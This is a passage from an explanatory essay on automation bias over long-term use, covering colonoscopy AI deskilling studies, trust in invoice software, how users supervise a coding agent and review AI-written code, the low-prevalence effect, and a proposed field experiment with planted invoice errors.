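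However, the study had no comparison group of centres without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that people with decades of experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

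Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points. If the endoscopists' skill and patients had stayed the same, they should have found adenomas in about 36 per cent of colonoscopies with AI, but they found them in only 25 per cent. Either the endoscopists had become worse, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Adjusting for age and sex cannot rule out a change in patients, because more than a third of cases had no recorded reason for referral.

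The researchers point out that a trial alternating days with and without AI will exaggerate the benefit of AI if using it on some days makes endoscopists worse on the others. Detection with AI was 3 points higher than in unaided colonoscopies in the same months, but 3 points lower than in the months before AI was introduced.

### A habit or a lost skill

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and focus on other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each image for polyps and more on bringing the whole lining of the bowel into view. They describe this as unsafe only if clinicians lose the skills they need for times when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, the Polish researchers describe their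 own study as hypothesis-generating.

A Norwegian trial tested what happened after the software was taken away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

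| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss might therefore disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. That would fit a habit of waiting for the software's marks better than a lasting loss of skill. Both papers cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI.

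The Norwegian result is not strong evidence that using AI leaves skills intact. For the experienced group, the 95 per cent interval includes a fall of about five points. These endoscopists also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and come to rely on it very little. For the inexperienced group, the first and last phases were an average of 17 months apart, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

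Most trials cannot show how using AI affects endoscopists' later performance without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, an analysis of randomised trials, notes that all of them measured detection with the software on and none tested endoscopists afterwards with it off.

### Relying more without trusting more

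If endoscopists' skills do fade, Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence implies that reliance can rise even though trust stays the same. Suppose an endoscopist thinks the software is right about 85 per cent of doubtful spots and that she is right about 90 per cent of them. When they disagree, she follows her own judgement. After a year of letting the software look first, she thinks she would get only 80 per cent right, so she now follows the software when they disagree, including when it is wrong.

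A doctor may also catch fewer errors without any change in confidence. She needs some independent idea of the right answer to reject a wrong suggestion. The editorial *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that an experienced surgeon can test AI advice against years of cases, while a trainee may have only the advice itself. A surgeon whose judgement had faded would be closer to the trainee's position. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled the least experienced radiologists most, which supports the general point.

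Fading skill also makes automation bias harder to measure. Suppose endoscopists miss 20 of 100 polyps when working alone, and 35 of 100 that the software fails to mark when it is on. The 15 extra misses are the measure of automation bias. A year later, their skill has faded and they miss 35 in both conditions. A study that compared only the two later figures would find no automation bias, although the patients are no better off. Comparing the later figures with the original 20 would show the harm, provided the patients were similar.

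### Ten months with new invoice software

Endoscopists in the colonoscopy studies were not asked how much they trusted the AI. Researchers did ask about trust at a German public university that switched from paper invoices to an electronic system in August 2020. The system was ordinary office software, not AI, and staff who handled invoices had to use it. The researchers surveyed them a month before the launch, shortly after first use, and five and ten months after the launch. Of 1,176 eligible employees, 313 answered at least one survey.

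Average trust began at 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 7. It rose once people had used the system, changed little up to the fifth month, then rose again by the tenth. The university held extra training between the last two surveys, which may explain the second rise, but the study had no comparison group without training.

The factors that trust depended on also changed. The table gives standardised coefficients. A larger coefficient means that a factor is more closely related to trust after accounting for the other factors. "None" means that the relationship was not statistically significant.

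| Factor | Before launch | First use | 5 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General disposition to trust technology | 0.22 | None | None | None |
| Usability | Not asked | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Reliability | Not asked | 0.22 | 0.30 | None |
| Credibility of the system's information | Not asked | None | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Abilities of the staff responsible for it | Not asked | None | None | 0.19 |

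People's general disposition to trust technology was related to their trust in the system only before they had used it. This suggests that even brief experience can outweigh disposition. But the researchers could ask about usability and reliability only after the launch. If more trusting people also rated the system as easier to use, the usability scores may account for some of the effect of their disposition.

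Usability mattered most at first, and credibility became statistically significant only later. A possible reason is that employees can tell within minutes whether software is awkward, but may need months of handling invoices to judge whether its information is right. This explanation is tentative because the change in credibility's coefficient was not significant. If it is correct, a first session mainly measures how people respond to a system's ease of use, which is a poor guide to how often the system is wrong.

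The researchers measured reliance as the drop in how often employees copied and printed invoices, which the new system had made unnecessary. Employees who trusted the system more had cut back more at first use (0.27) and after five months (0.20). After ten months, the relationship was no longer significant (0.08), perhaps because working without paper had become a habit.

Employees who trusted the system also said they performed better and felt less strain. However, the researchers did not plant any wrong invoices, so the study measured acceptance of a new way of working rather than automation bias.

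### Letting a coding agent run

AI agents carry out tasks as well as giving advice. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software. By default, it asks for approval before changing a file or running a command, but users can let it proceed without asking. Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so many of them exceed the length of a one-hour experiment on their first day.

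Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise the agent as they gain experience. A turn is a stretch of work that the agent does before it stops. Blockchain News, a trade site, gives these figures from the analysis:

| Behaviour | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
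| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users thus gave the agent more freedom but also stopped it more often. Both changes can reflect a different way of supervising. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens and seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt to stop the agent. A user who spotted the same errors either way would therefore interrupt more often under automatic approval.

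Longer turns could raise the interruption rate too, since they give users more time to step in. Anthropic found that the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

New users who approved every action may not have been checking much either. Anthropic says in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Clinical alerts have a similar effect, except that here the careless response lets the action go ahead. A user who turns on automatic approval may be giving up a check they had already stopped doing carefully.

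Anthropic interprets these changes as a gradual build-up of trust, but acknowledges that some users may simply be adjusting the default settings to suit themselves. The most experienced users are also unusual. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start, and people who had bad experiences with it may have stopped using it.

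We also cannot tell from the company's logs how many wrong actions users accepted. Suppose two programmers each interrupt their agent in 9 turns out of 100, always for good reason. If the first programmer's agent goes wrong in 10 turns, one error gets through. If the second programmer's agent goes wrong in 30 turns, 21 errors get through. Because the interruption rate is the same, someone would have to judge the agent's work independently to tell the two cases apart, including faults discovered only after the session.

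### Twice as much code to review

When a programmer misses an agent's error, a colleague may still catch it. In many companies, a programmer submits changes as a pull request, which someone else reviews before the changes join the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

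Researchers at one company compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used coworkers whose AI use had not changed to allow for general trends. Each developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, then kept growing as they used it more. The company nearly doubled its output in the tenth month. By the end, it had labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

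The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and automated review soon covered more of them than human review did. When people reviewed code, they increasingly approved it without comment. A reviewer with five hours a week has half an hour for each of ten pull requests but only 15 minutes for each of 20, and the added pull requests at this company were also larger. The reviewer would check each one less closely even if their trust in AI had not changed.

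Approval without comment can also have harmless explanations. The code may have needed no changes, or an automated reviewer may already have raised the obvious points. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did fixes after merging, which is some evidence that quality held up. But if the number of changes doubles and the same proportion go wrong, twice as many faulty changes reach the main code. Developers also reverse only the changes whose faults they notice, and changes from the busiest months had little time to cause trouble before the study ended.

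The study therefore shows less human checking per change, but does not establish automation bias. To establish that, researchers would need to know how often reviewers missed faults that the automated reviewer had not flagged, and how often they would have missed the same faults without the automated reviewer.

Open-source projects may have a similar problem. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors without code ownership got this work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The study does not show whether reviewers became less careful over time.

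### Wrong answers from assistants that keep improving

The most direct evidence would come from a study in which the same people used a language-model assistant, such as a chatbot, repeatedly over several months, with errors planted in its answers. It is unclear whether anyone ran such a study in 2025 or 2026. The Eindhoven experiments described earlier followed people's use of AI over repeated decisions, but the longest lasted only two weeks.

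Shorter studies suggest that people can rely on language models both too much and too little. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors even though they had been trained to use AI. In another trial, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases, and doctors without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors with access may have rejected good advice or not known how to ask for it. If experience taught them to use the model better, they would probably follow more of its correct answers, and perhaps more of its wrong ones. Results from their first session would then underestimate their later reliance.

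Someone who relies on an assistant more after a year may also be right to do so, because the assistant has improved. During the study by He and colleagues, Anthropic released several new models, including two that people at the time considered large advances for coding agents. Anthropic found that the length of Claude Code's longest turns rose smoothly across such releases, which it said suggested that greater ability was not the only cause. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists growing trust, more ambitious tasks and continual product improvements as likely contributors. A smooth rise does not distinguish between these causes, because users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do.

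Improving an AI assistant can also increase automation bias while reducing harm. Suppose an assistant gives 10 wrong answers in 100, and its user accepts four of them. A year later, a better version gives two wrong answers in 100, and the user accepts both. The share of wrong answers accepted has risen from 40 to 100 per cent, but the number accepted has halved. The remaining two may also be harder to recognise than the old version's errors, so the user could accept both without having become less careful.

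## How far a one-session result carries over to long use

No one has yet planted errors in an assistant's answers over months of use, so anyone predicting long-run automation bias has to start from single sessions and allow for what made them unusual. The table lists six ways a first session can differ from ordinary use. "Up" means the difference makes the session's estimate of automation bias too high, and "down" means too low.

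| Feature of the session | Mechanism | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Curious people go along with the machine, while wary people watch it closely | Up or down |
| Trust in the experimenter | People want to help, or assume that nobody will let them come to harm | Mostly up |
| Unusually frequent errors | People come to expect errors and look for them | Down |
| Missing stakes | Checking takes effort, and a mistake costs nothing | Mostly up |
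| No earlier reliable run | People have had no reason to stop checking | Down |
| No chance to learn | People cannot find out which outputs to doubt | Up, if they would notice the errors in later use |

A researcher can't tell how a one-session result would differ in long use just by counting the effects in each direction, because one large effect may outweigh several small ones. Research on demand effects and on missed rare targets gives some idea of how large those two effects are.

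### Wanting to help the researcher

Demand characteristics are the cues that show participants what a researcher hopes to find. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) quotes a 1908 remark about participants' "cheerful willingness to assist the investigator". According to *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, Orne thought that people believed in the importance of science and tried to help by being a "good subject".

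The average effect seems to be small. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately varied these cues. Participants shifted towards the expected result by 0.21 standard deviations on average, although the effects varied. If half a group would follow a wrong instruction anyway, and people's inclination to follow is normally distributed, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 58 per cent, far short of the unanimous following that Robinette and colleagues saw in their mock fire.

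Stronger cues about what researchers want can have larger effects. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which de Quidt and colleagues told players of economic games that they would be doing the researchers a favour by acting in a certain way. This moved behaviour by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations. The largest shift would raise a rate of 50 per cent to about 86 per cent. Another team used the same wording in other games and found only small, inconsistent effects.

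Woodley and colleagues tested weaker cues on 2,252 people online. In one experiment, participants divided a dollar with a stranger. Of those told that the researchers expected generosity, 57 per cent thought this was the hypothesis, compared with 14 per cent of those told nothing. But the first group gave away 35 cents on average and the second 32, a difference that was not significant.

Participants in these online experiments had no researcher in the room. Woodley and colleagues report that the earlier meta-analysis found smaller demand effects online than in person, so these effects may have influenced behavior more in the mock fire than they would in an online task. In the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, however, people online reversed their identifications more often than students in the laboratory did. The two groups differed in other ways, but if an experimenter's presence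 had caused most of the deference, one would expect more reversals in the laboratory.

People who guess the hypothesis may also act against it. Woodley and colleagues cite a study in which regular players of violent video games played down their aggression when they thought researchers wanted to link it to the games. A volunteer who suspects that an experiment is about gullibility might likewise deliberately ignore the robot.

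*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* concludes that good design normally deals with participants' wish to please the researchers, and that researchers can put bounds on its effect if doubts remain. In a study of a decision aid, they could tell one group that they expect people to follow its advice and another that they expect people to reject it. If both groups follow about the same share of wrong advice, the wish to please probably matters little.

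This would not test whether having a university in charge makes participants feel safe. Removing all social pressure from the estimate might also be a mistake, because a clerk whose manager is keen on a new AI tool faces similar pressure at work.

### One error in a thousand

Accurate machines create a different problem, because few participants will see one fail. If each output has a chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of meeting at least one error in n trials is

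1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to a session of 20 trials and to 1,000 uses:

| Outputs that are wrong | Chance of an error in 20 trials | Participants needed for 100 to meet one | Chance of an error in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | About 115 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | About 550 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | About 5,050 | 63% |

Few laboratories can recruit 5,000 people to see how 100 of them respond to an error, so researchers plant errors instead. In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022), for example, the researchers corrupted about 15 per cent of the recommendations in a meal-delivery game, warned participants that some suggestions might be poor, and asked them to identify the poor ones.

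Medical researchers often add extra cases of disease for the same reason. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 85 of the 220 women had cancer, and the AI missed eight of their 95 cancers, or about one for every 28 women. In ordinary screening, where about 0.3 per cent of women have cancer, an AI that missed the same share of cancers would miss roughly one for every 4,000 women. A radiologist supervising it there might go months without a chance to correct it.

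### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People who supervise an accurate machine are looking for rare errors, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, prevalence being the share of cases that contain a target. In an early study by Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only one display in 100 did.

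Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. Cancer remained rare, at about 1 per cent of cases, and no radiologist reported recognising an added one. Nine months later, six of them each read all 100 in about three hours in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer.

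The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic but only 12 per cent of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not especially hard to see.

The clinic differed from the laboratory in more than the rarity of cancer, and interruptions or tiredness might have contributed to the higher miss rate there. Evans and colleagues think motivation is an unlikely explanation, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health depends on it. Whatever the cause, a researcher who predicted the clinic's misses from the laboratory session would have expected fewer than half of the actual number.

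The radiologists missed cancers, which can happen without relying on a machine. They had overlays from computer-aided detection software, but Evans and colleagues did not compare the cancers the software marked with the ones it missed. The experiment therefore shows how rarity can affect checking in general, and applying the result to automation bias is an inference.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. Sensitivity (how well people can tell a target from anything else) did not change reliably, but the criterion (how much evidence people want before they report a target) rose by 1.80 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

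People's criterion for calling something an error can also shift when they check a machine's work. A clerk may notice that an amount looks odd but approve it because the software has always been right before. This is often sensible, since most odd-looking amounts from accurate software are correct, but it lets the rare error through.

The shift was larger when researchers told people after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues therefore suggest that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the low-prevalence effect compared with jobs that provide little feedback. But Evans and colleagues found many more misses in the clinic, even though radiologists do not find out immediately whether a mammogram they passed was clear. Few of the combined studies went below 1 per cent prevalence, so their results are a poor guide to software that is wrong once in 1,000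 uses.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute missed rare targets mainly to mind wandering, based on 60 people who searched for targets present in 10 or 50 per cent of displays. If people miss automation errors mainly because they expect few, a short experiment with rare errors could reproduce the problem. But a varied hour in a laboratory will probably understate how often people miss errors if the cause is that their minds wander during long stretches without one.

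### Planted errors that teach people to look

Planting errors can make people more watchful. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. Ordinarily, one display in ten contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays, all containing a T and followed by feedback, among 250 ordinary ones. This raised the share of all displays with a T to 25 per cent, and students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays.

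Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to targets seeming more frequent, rather than to feedback alone. The improvement was mainly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Participants in an experiment that plants six errors of the same kind in 20 outputs may therefore learn to catch that kind of error but still miss others.

People may not become watchful after frequent errors if they don't notice them, and perhaps this happened in the gauge experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. Planted errors are therefore most likely to distort an experiment if participants notice them or the researchers point them out.

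Participants who see frequent errors also don't get the long reliable run that can lead people to stop checking. In the house-hunting experiment, people who had already had one session of good advice submitted far more of the wrong suggestions they opened than newcomers did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour. If so, someone who sees six errors in the first 20 outputs may remain cautious for some time, but might have become complacent if the same software had made fewer errors early on.

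### When checking costs effort and mistakes cost nothing

Participants usually receive the same payment or course credit whether or not they check carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions attributed to AI when a correction took extra effort. People may find that effort more worthwhile in a job where they have to answer for the result.

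In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal, but prevalence affected performance more than reward did. The radiologists also missed more cancers in the clinic, where they believed they were examining real patients, than in the laboratory. Adding stakes to a one-hour experiment would make it more realistic, but would not reproduce the effect of months without an error.

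### How long studies can mislead

A long study avoids some of these problems, but it can show a change when no individual has changed. Suppose 100 users follow wrong advice half of the time on average. The 30 most sceptical, who follow it 20 per cent of the time, stop taking part. The average among the other 70 is

(100 × 50% − 30 × 20%) / 70 = 63%

A researcher who compared the two averages would report a rise of 13 percentage points. If the 30 people who left had instead been the most trusting, averaging 80 per cent, the average would have fallen to 37 per cent.

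Comparing the remaining 70 with their own first results would correctly show no change among them, but not how the 30 who left would have behaved later. The final average for all 100 would be 44 per cent if those 30 had followed no wrong advice, and 74 per cent if they had followed all of it. The researcher can narrow this range only by finding out what happened to those who left.

People's choices about when to use a system can have a similar effect. Suppose someone checks 90 per cent of a program's answers to hard questions and 30 per cent of its answers to easy ones. At first they ask equal numbers of each, so they check 60 per cent overall. Later, nine out of ten of their questions are easy, and the overall share falls to 36 per cent, although they still check the same share of each kind. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues recommend experimental control in studies of everyday driving.

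Software can also improve during a study, as Volvo's driving system did between groups of drivers. It would be fairer to compare long-term users with newcomers who try the latest version at the end of the study than with newcomers who used the first version months earlier.

Questionnaires may change behaviour as well. A monthly question about how often someone checks the software could remind them to check it. Researchers could measure this effect by sending the questions to a random half of the participants.

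Researchers can study the effect of experience more quickly by comparing novices with veterans on the same day, but the veterans may have been different before they gained that experience. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice less than half as often as the public (3.9 per cent compared with 9.0 per cent), but were at least as reluctant to follow correct advice. Their training may have helped them resist errors, but the academy also selects its students. Similarly, a group of people who have used a program for five years leaves out most of those who disliked it enough to give it up.

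Repeating the same test with and without the machine also lets researchers separate the effect of practice at the task from that of experience with the machine. For *Integrating Constrained Experiments in Long-Term Human–Robot Interaction Using Task- and Scenario-Based Prototyping*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2015) followed 12 people at the Robot House for eight weeks. In the second, fifth and eighth weeks, participants moved 100 plastic balls between rooms using one hand, and sorted letter tiles into a medicine dispenser. They did each task both with a robot's help and alone.

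The participants showed signs of adapting to the robot when they carried balls, but found using it for the tiles more frustrating in the later weeks. Syrdal and colleagues explain that live robot experiments usually involve few people because the experiments take so much time and money.

### A design that could separate the processes

Suppose a large company introduces software that compares invoices with orders and flags any mismatch. Clerks still have to check each invoice before approving it. Researchers could randomly assign clerks to start using the software six months, one month or one day before a fixed test week. Clerks would do the same work unaided until they started, so the groups would differ only in their experience with the software. Everyone would use the same version in the test week.

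During that week, each clerk would receive one planted invoice that the software would fail to flag, such as a bill for 12 chairs when the company had ordered 10. For a random half of each group, the researchers would switch the software off before the invoice arrived. The difference in miss rates with and without the software would measure automation bias, in this case omission errors. Testing commission errors would need a separate group of clerks and an invoice that the software wrongly flagged.

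Planting only one failure per clerk would preserve the first-failure effect and barely change how reliable the software appeared. The researchers would also record whether clerks opened the order, how long they spent on each invoice and which of the software's ordinary errors they had found. Before the test week, half of the clerks would rate their trust in the software and estimate how many mismatches it misses in 1,000 invoices. Another group of clerks who had used the software for six months could receive a redesigned screen shortly before the test.

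| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Longer use goes with a lower estimate of the software's errors and more misses | Clerks learned to trust it |
| Clerks expect as many errors as before but open the order less often | Behavioural adaptation |
| Long-term users with the redesigned screen behave like newcomers | Novelty or habituation |
| Longer use goes with more misses even when the software is off | Lost skill |

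More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, clerks who trust the software may also rearrange their work around it. The design would still show whether bias had risen or fallen overall, even if the researchers could not tell how much each cause contributed.

The researchers should keep every clerk in their assigned group, including those who stop using the software. They would send those clerks the planted invoice too, and ask any who had left the job why they left. Otherwise, the six-month group, unlike the one-day group, would contain only clerks who were content to keep using the software.

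### How many clerks it would take

Suppose the researchers want to compare one day of use with six months. They expect newcomers to miss the planted mismatch 35 per cent of the time and long-term users to miss it 50 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they need about this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

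With p₁ at 0.35 and p₂ at 0.50, the answer is 167 per group, or 334 clerks.

That calculation leaves out the clerks who work with the software off. If they miss 10 per cent of mismatches whatever their experience, automation bias is 25 percentage points after a day and 40 points after six months. The researchers must estimate four miss rates instead of two, and each adds uncertainty. The sum in square brackets rises from 0.4775 to 0.6575, so they need 230 clerks in each of four groups, or 920 in all. To detect a rise of 10 points instead of 15, they would need more than 2,000 in all.

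Low error rates are also hard to compare because so few people make the error. If newcomers and veterans differed as much as the public and the cadets did in *What is Human in Judgment?*, even the simpler comparison would need about 360 people per group.

A clerk who finds the planted invoice may warn the whole office. To prevent this, the researchers could give everyone in an office the same starting date and plant all of the office's invoices on one morning. But colleagues tend to work alike, so ten clerks in one office provide less information than ten clerks in different places. With ten clerks per office and a modest similarity between colleagues (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), the number of clerks needed rises by 45 per cent, from 920 to about 1,330.

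### Consent, secrecy and cost

Clerks would have to consent to the study without learning exactly what to look for. Evans and colleagues obtained written consent from all 14 radiologists and approval from the hospital's review board. They gave the planted mammograms fictitious names and numbers and blocked any official interpretation of them. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report. The researchers described even this small study as a challenge to organise.

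Agreeing to join a study could make clerks more wary. If all of them consented on the same day, before the first group received the software, any lasting wariness would at least affect the groups similarly. The researchers should also keep individual results from the employer, because clerks who fear punishment for missing an invoice may check more carefully than usual or refuse to take part.

Airports already test screeners openly with planted threats. Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test, and those who fall below a monthly standard have to retrain. Records from such a system could show how detection changes over years of service, but the planted images and feedback may keep screeners more alert than clerks who receive neither.

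The company can stop payment on a planted invoice, but researchers cannot safely hide a current patient's tumour from an AI. They would have to use old scans, and tests of drivers would need a closed track.

The company would also have to keep the software unchanged during the test week, which might mean delaying a security fix. Some clerks would wait almost six months for a tool that could save them time. But a company that planned to install the software office by office anyway could choose the order at random at little extra cost.
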